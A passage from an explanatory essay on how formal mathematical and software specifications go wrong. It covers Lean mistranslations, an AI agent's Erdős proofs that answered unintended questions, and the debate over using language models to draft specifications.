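| Translation into Lean | 252 (87%) | "All coefficients are odd" also covered the zeros beyond a polynomial's last term |
| Unstated conventions | 23 (8%) | The source meant only sufficiently large numbers but did not say so |
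| The source itself | 16 (5%) | A later paper wrote "equal to" where an earlier one had "at most" |

The first example shows how a small mistake can make a statement vacuous. Because zero is even, no polynomial satisfied the definition, so any claim about all polynomials that satisfied it would have been trivially true.

People found these mistakes, many of which human review had missed. Someone who knows both Lean and the relevant mathematics reviews every contribution, but a later audit of 100 statements still found at least 14 unfaithful ones. Seven of them were still valid problems at least as hard as the intended ones, four were impossible to prove, and three were too weak. Half of the 100 were textbook results or simple supporting statements, so the rate for research problems alone could differ.

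Misreadings can be far more common among the problems that AI systems solve. For *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran an AI agent on 700 Erdős problems listed as open. The agent wrote its proofs in prose, and mathematicians gave definite grades to 200 of them. They judged 63 technically correct, but only 13 of those addressed the intended problem. The other 50, or 79% of the correct proofs, answered a different question, often a trivial one.

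Most of these misreadings arose because nobody had given the agent the website's definitions, so it chose another accepted meaning of a technical term. Some came from errors in the sources. For problem 75, the website had accurately copied a paper in which Erdős had misstated the problem, and the researchers learned of the error only when they consulted outside experts. Feng and colleagues point out that formal verification cannot help with this difficulty.

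The proportion can be this high even if most of the problems were stated correctly. Suppose 5% of 700 problems have a flaw that makes them easy, and an AI system solves 80% of those but only 1% of the rest. It then solves 28 flawed problems and about 7 sound ones, so about 80% of the problems it solves are flawed. A similar effect is likely in software if engineers or AI systems keep whichever specifications they manage to prove, because specifications that are too weak are easier to satisfy.

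Mathematicians use this effect to find errors. Formal Conjectures regularly runs provers on its collection, and people inspect any statement that a prover unexpectedly proves or disproves. Most of these statements turn out to be faulty. Contributors also write statements before anybody has a proof, which makes it harder to adjust a statement to fit a proof. When OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026, its Lean proof used the project's existing statement with only technical changes.

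Software engineers would find it harder to use surprise as a warning, because an easy proof about a payment system looks like the result of good engineering, whereas an easy proof of a problem that has been open for decades makes experts suspicious. Comparable mistakes occur in software, such as GPT-4's specification for shared elements and IronFleet's gap over duplicate requests. In both cases, someone had to look for the gap by changing an output or the code.

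Vague wording can also delay agreement on whether a problem is solved. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts that when Kevin Barreto announced an Aristotle proof on 4 January 2026, the problem statement on the website was vague and Erdős's intention was unclear. People considered the problem fully resolved only after further work with GPT-5.2 Pro and a new Aristotle proof two days later. A software project may have no community of experts willing to work that long on clarifying one sentence.

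### The dispute over cheap specifications

Lahiri thinks language models could make formal specifications common. Developers now accept large amounts of AI-written code with little or no review, so they need another way to check it. Tools for testing and proving programs already exist, but they need a specification to check against, and writing one by hand has been too much work for most software. If models write the drafts, a team can choose how much to specify, from a few tests where misunderstanding is likely to a full contract where failure would be serious.

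He points to early results at several levels. Postconditions that models wrote from ordinary descriptions caught one in eight real bugs in a collection of large Java projects. Another tool writes class invariants, which are conditions that a data structure must always satisfy. One well-chosen invariant can replace hundreds of specifications for individual functions, so a person has much less to review. 3DGen turned prose standards for 20 network formats into formal descriptions, and software used those descriptions to generate provably correct programs for reading the data.

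The main objection is that formalizing by hand is slow partly because people stop to ask questions, as the team working on the aircraft engine controller did. If a model fills the gaps itself, nobody asks those questions. On this view, some of the benefit of formalizing comes from the manual effort that Lahiri wants to remove.

How serious this is depends on what the easily produced specification replaces. Most software has no formal specification, so its developers are not having those conversations now. A few approved tests would be an improvement, even if they covered only part of what users want. But specialists already work through each requirement for an engine controller, and replacing them with an automatic translation could lose a great deal. Lahiri's proposal is safer than full automation because he treats the user as the only authority on whether a specification is right, and he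 lists how to choose which questions to ask her as an unsolved problem.

Several studies offer evidence on whether tools can keep the questions while removing the labour. TiCoder shows that software can generate useful questions with little effort, at least for small programs. But its questions are about differences between candidate programs, whereas the engine team also asked what terms meant and whether the cause of an event mattered. The Tamagotchi experiment suggested that a chance to question the customer reduces misreadings. In Feng and colleagues' study, an agent produced 50 irrelevant proofs, many of which it could have avoided by checking which definition the website used.

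Formal Conjectures suggests that people can keep questioning the original statements even when AI makes formalization easier. Most of the recent contributors use AI tools to write their statements, and the project still sends corrections back to its sources. For instance, repeated attempts to formalize Erdős problem 978 led to several new conditions in the original wording. However, the project's reviewers know the subject and care about the answer, and a company that adopts AI to save specialists' time may not have such reviewers.

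A fair comparison would give two sets of teams the same incomplete requirements and access to the same stakeholders. One set would formalize the requirements by hand and the other with a model. Researchers would count the questions each team asked, then let stakeholders use the finished systems and record the needs that each specification had missed. It would also help to add a third set of teams that used a model but had to spend the saved time on conversations with stakeholders, since the effect of producing specifications faster may depend mostly on what people do with that time.
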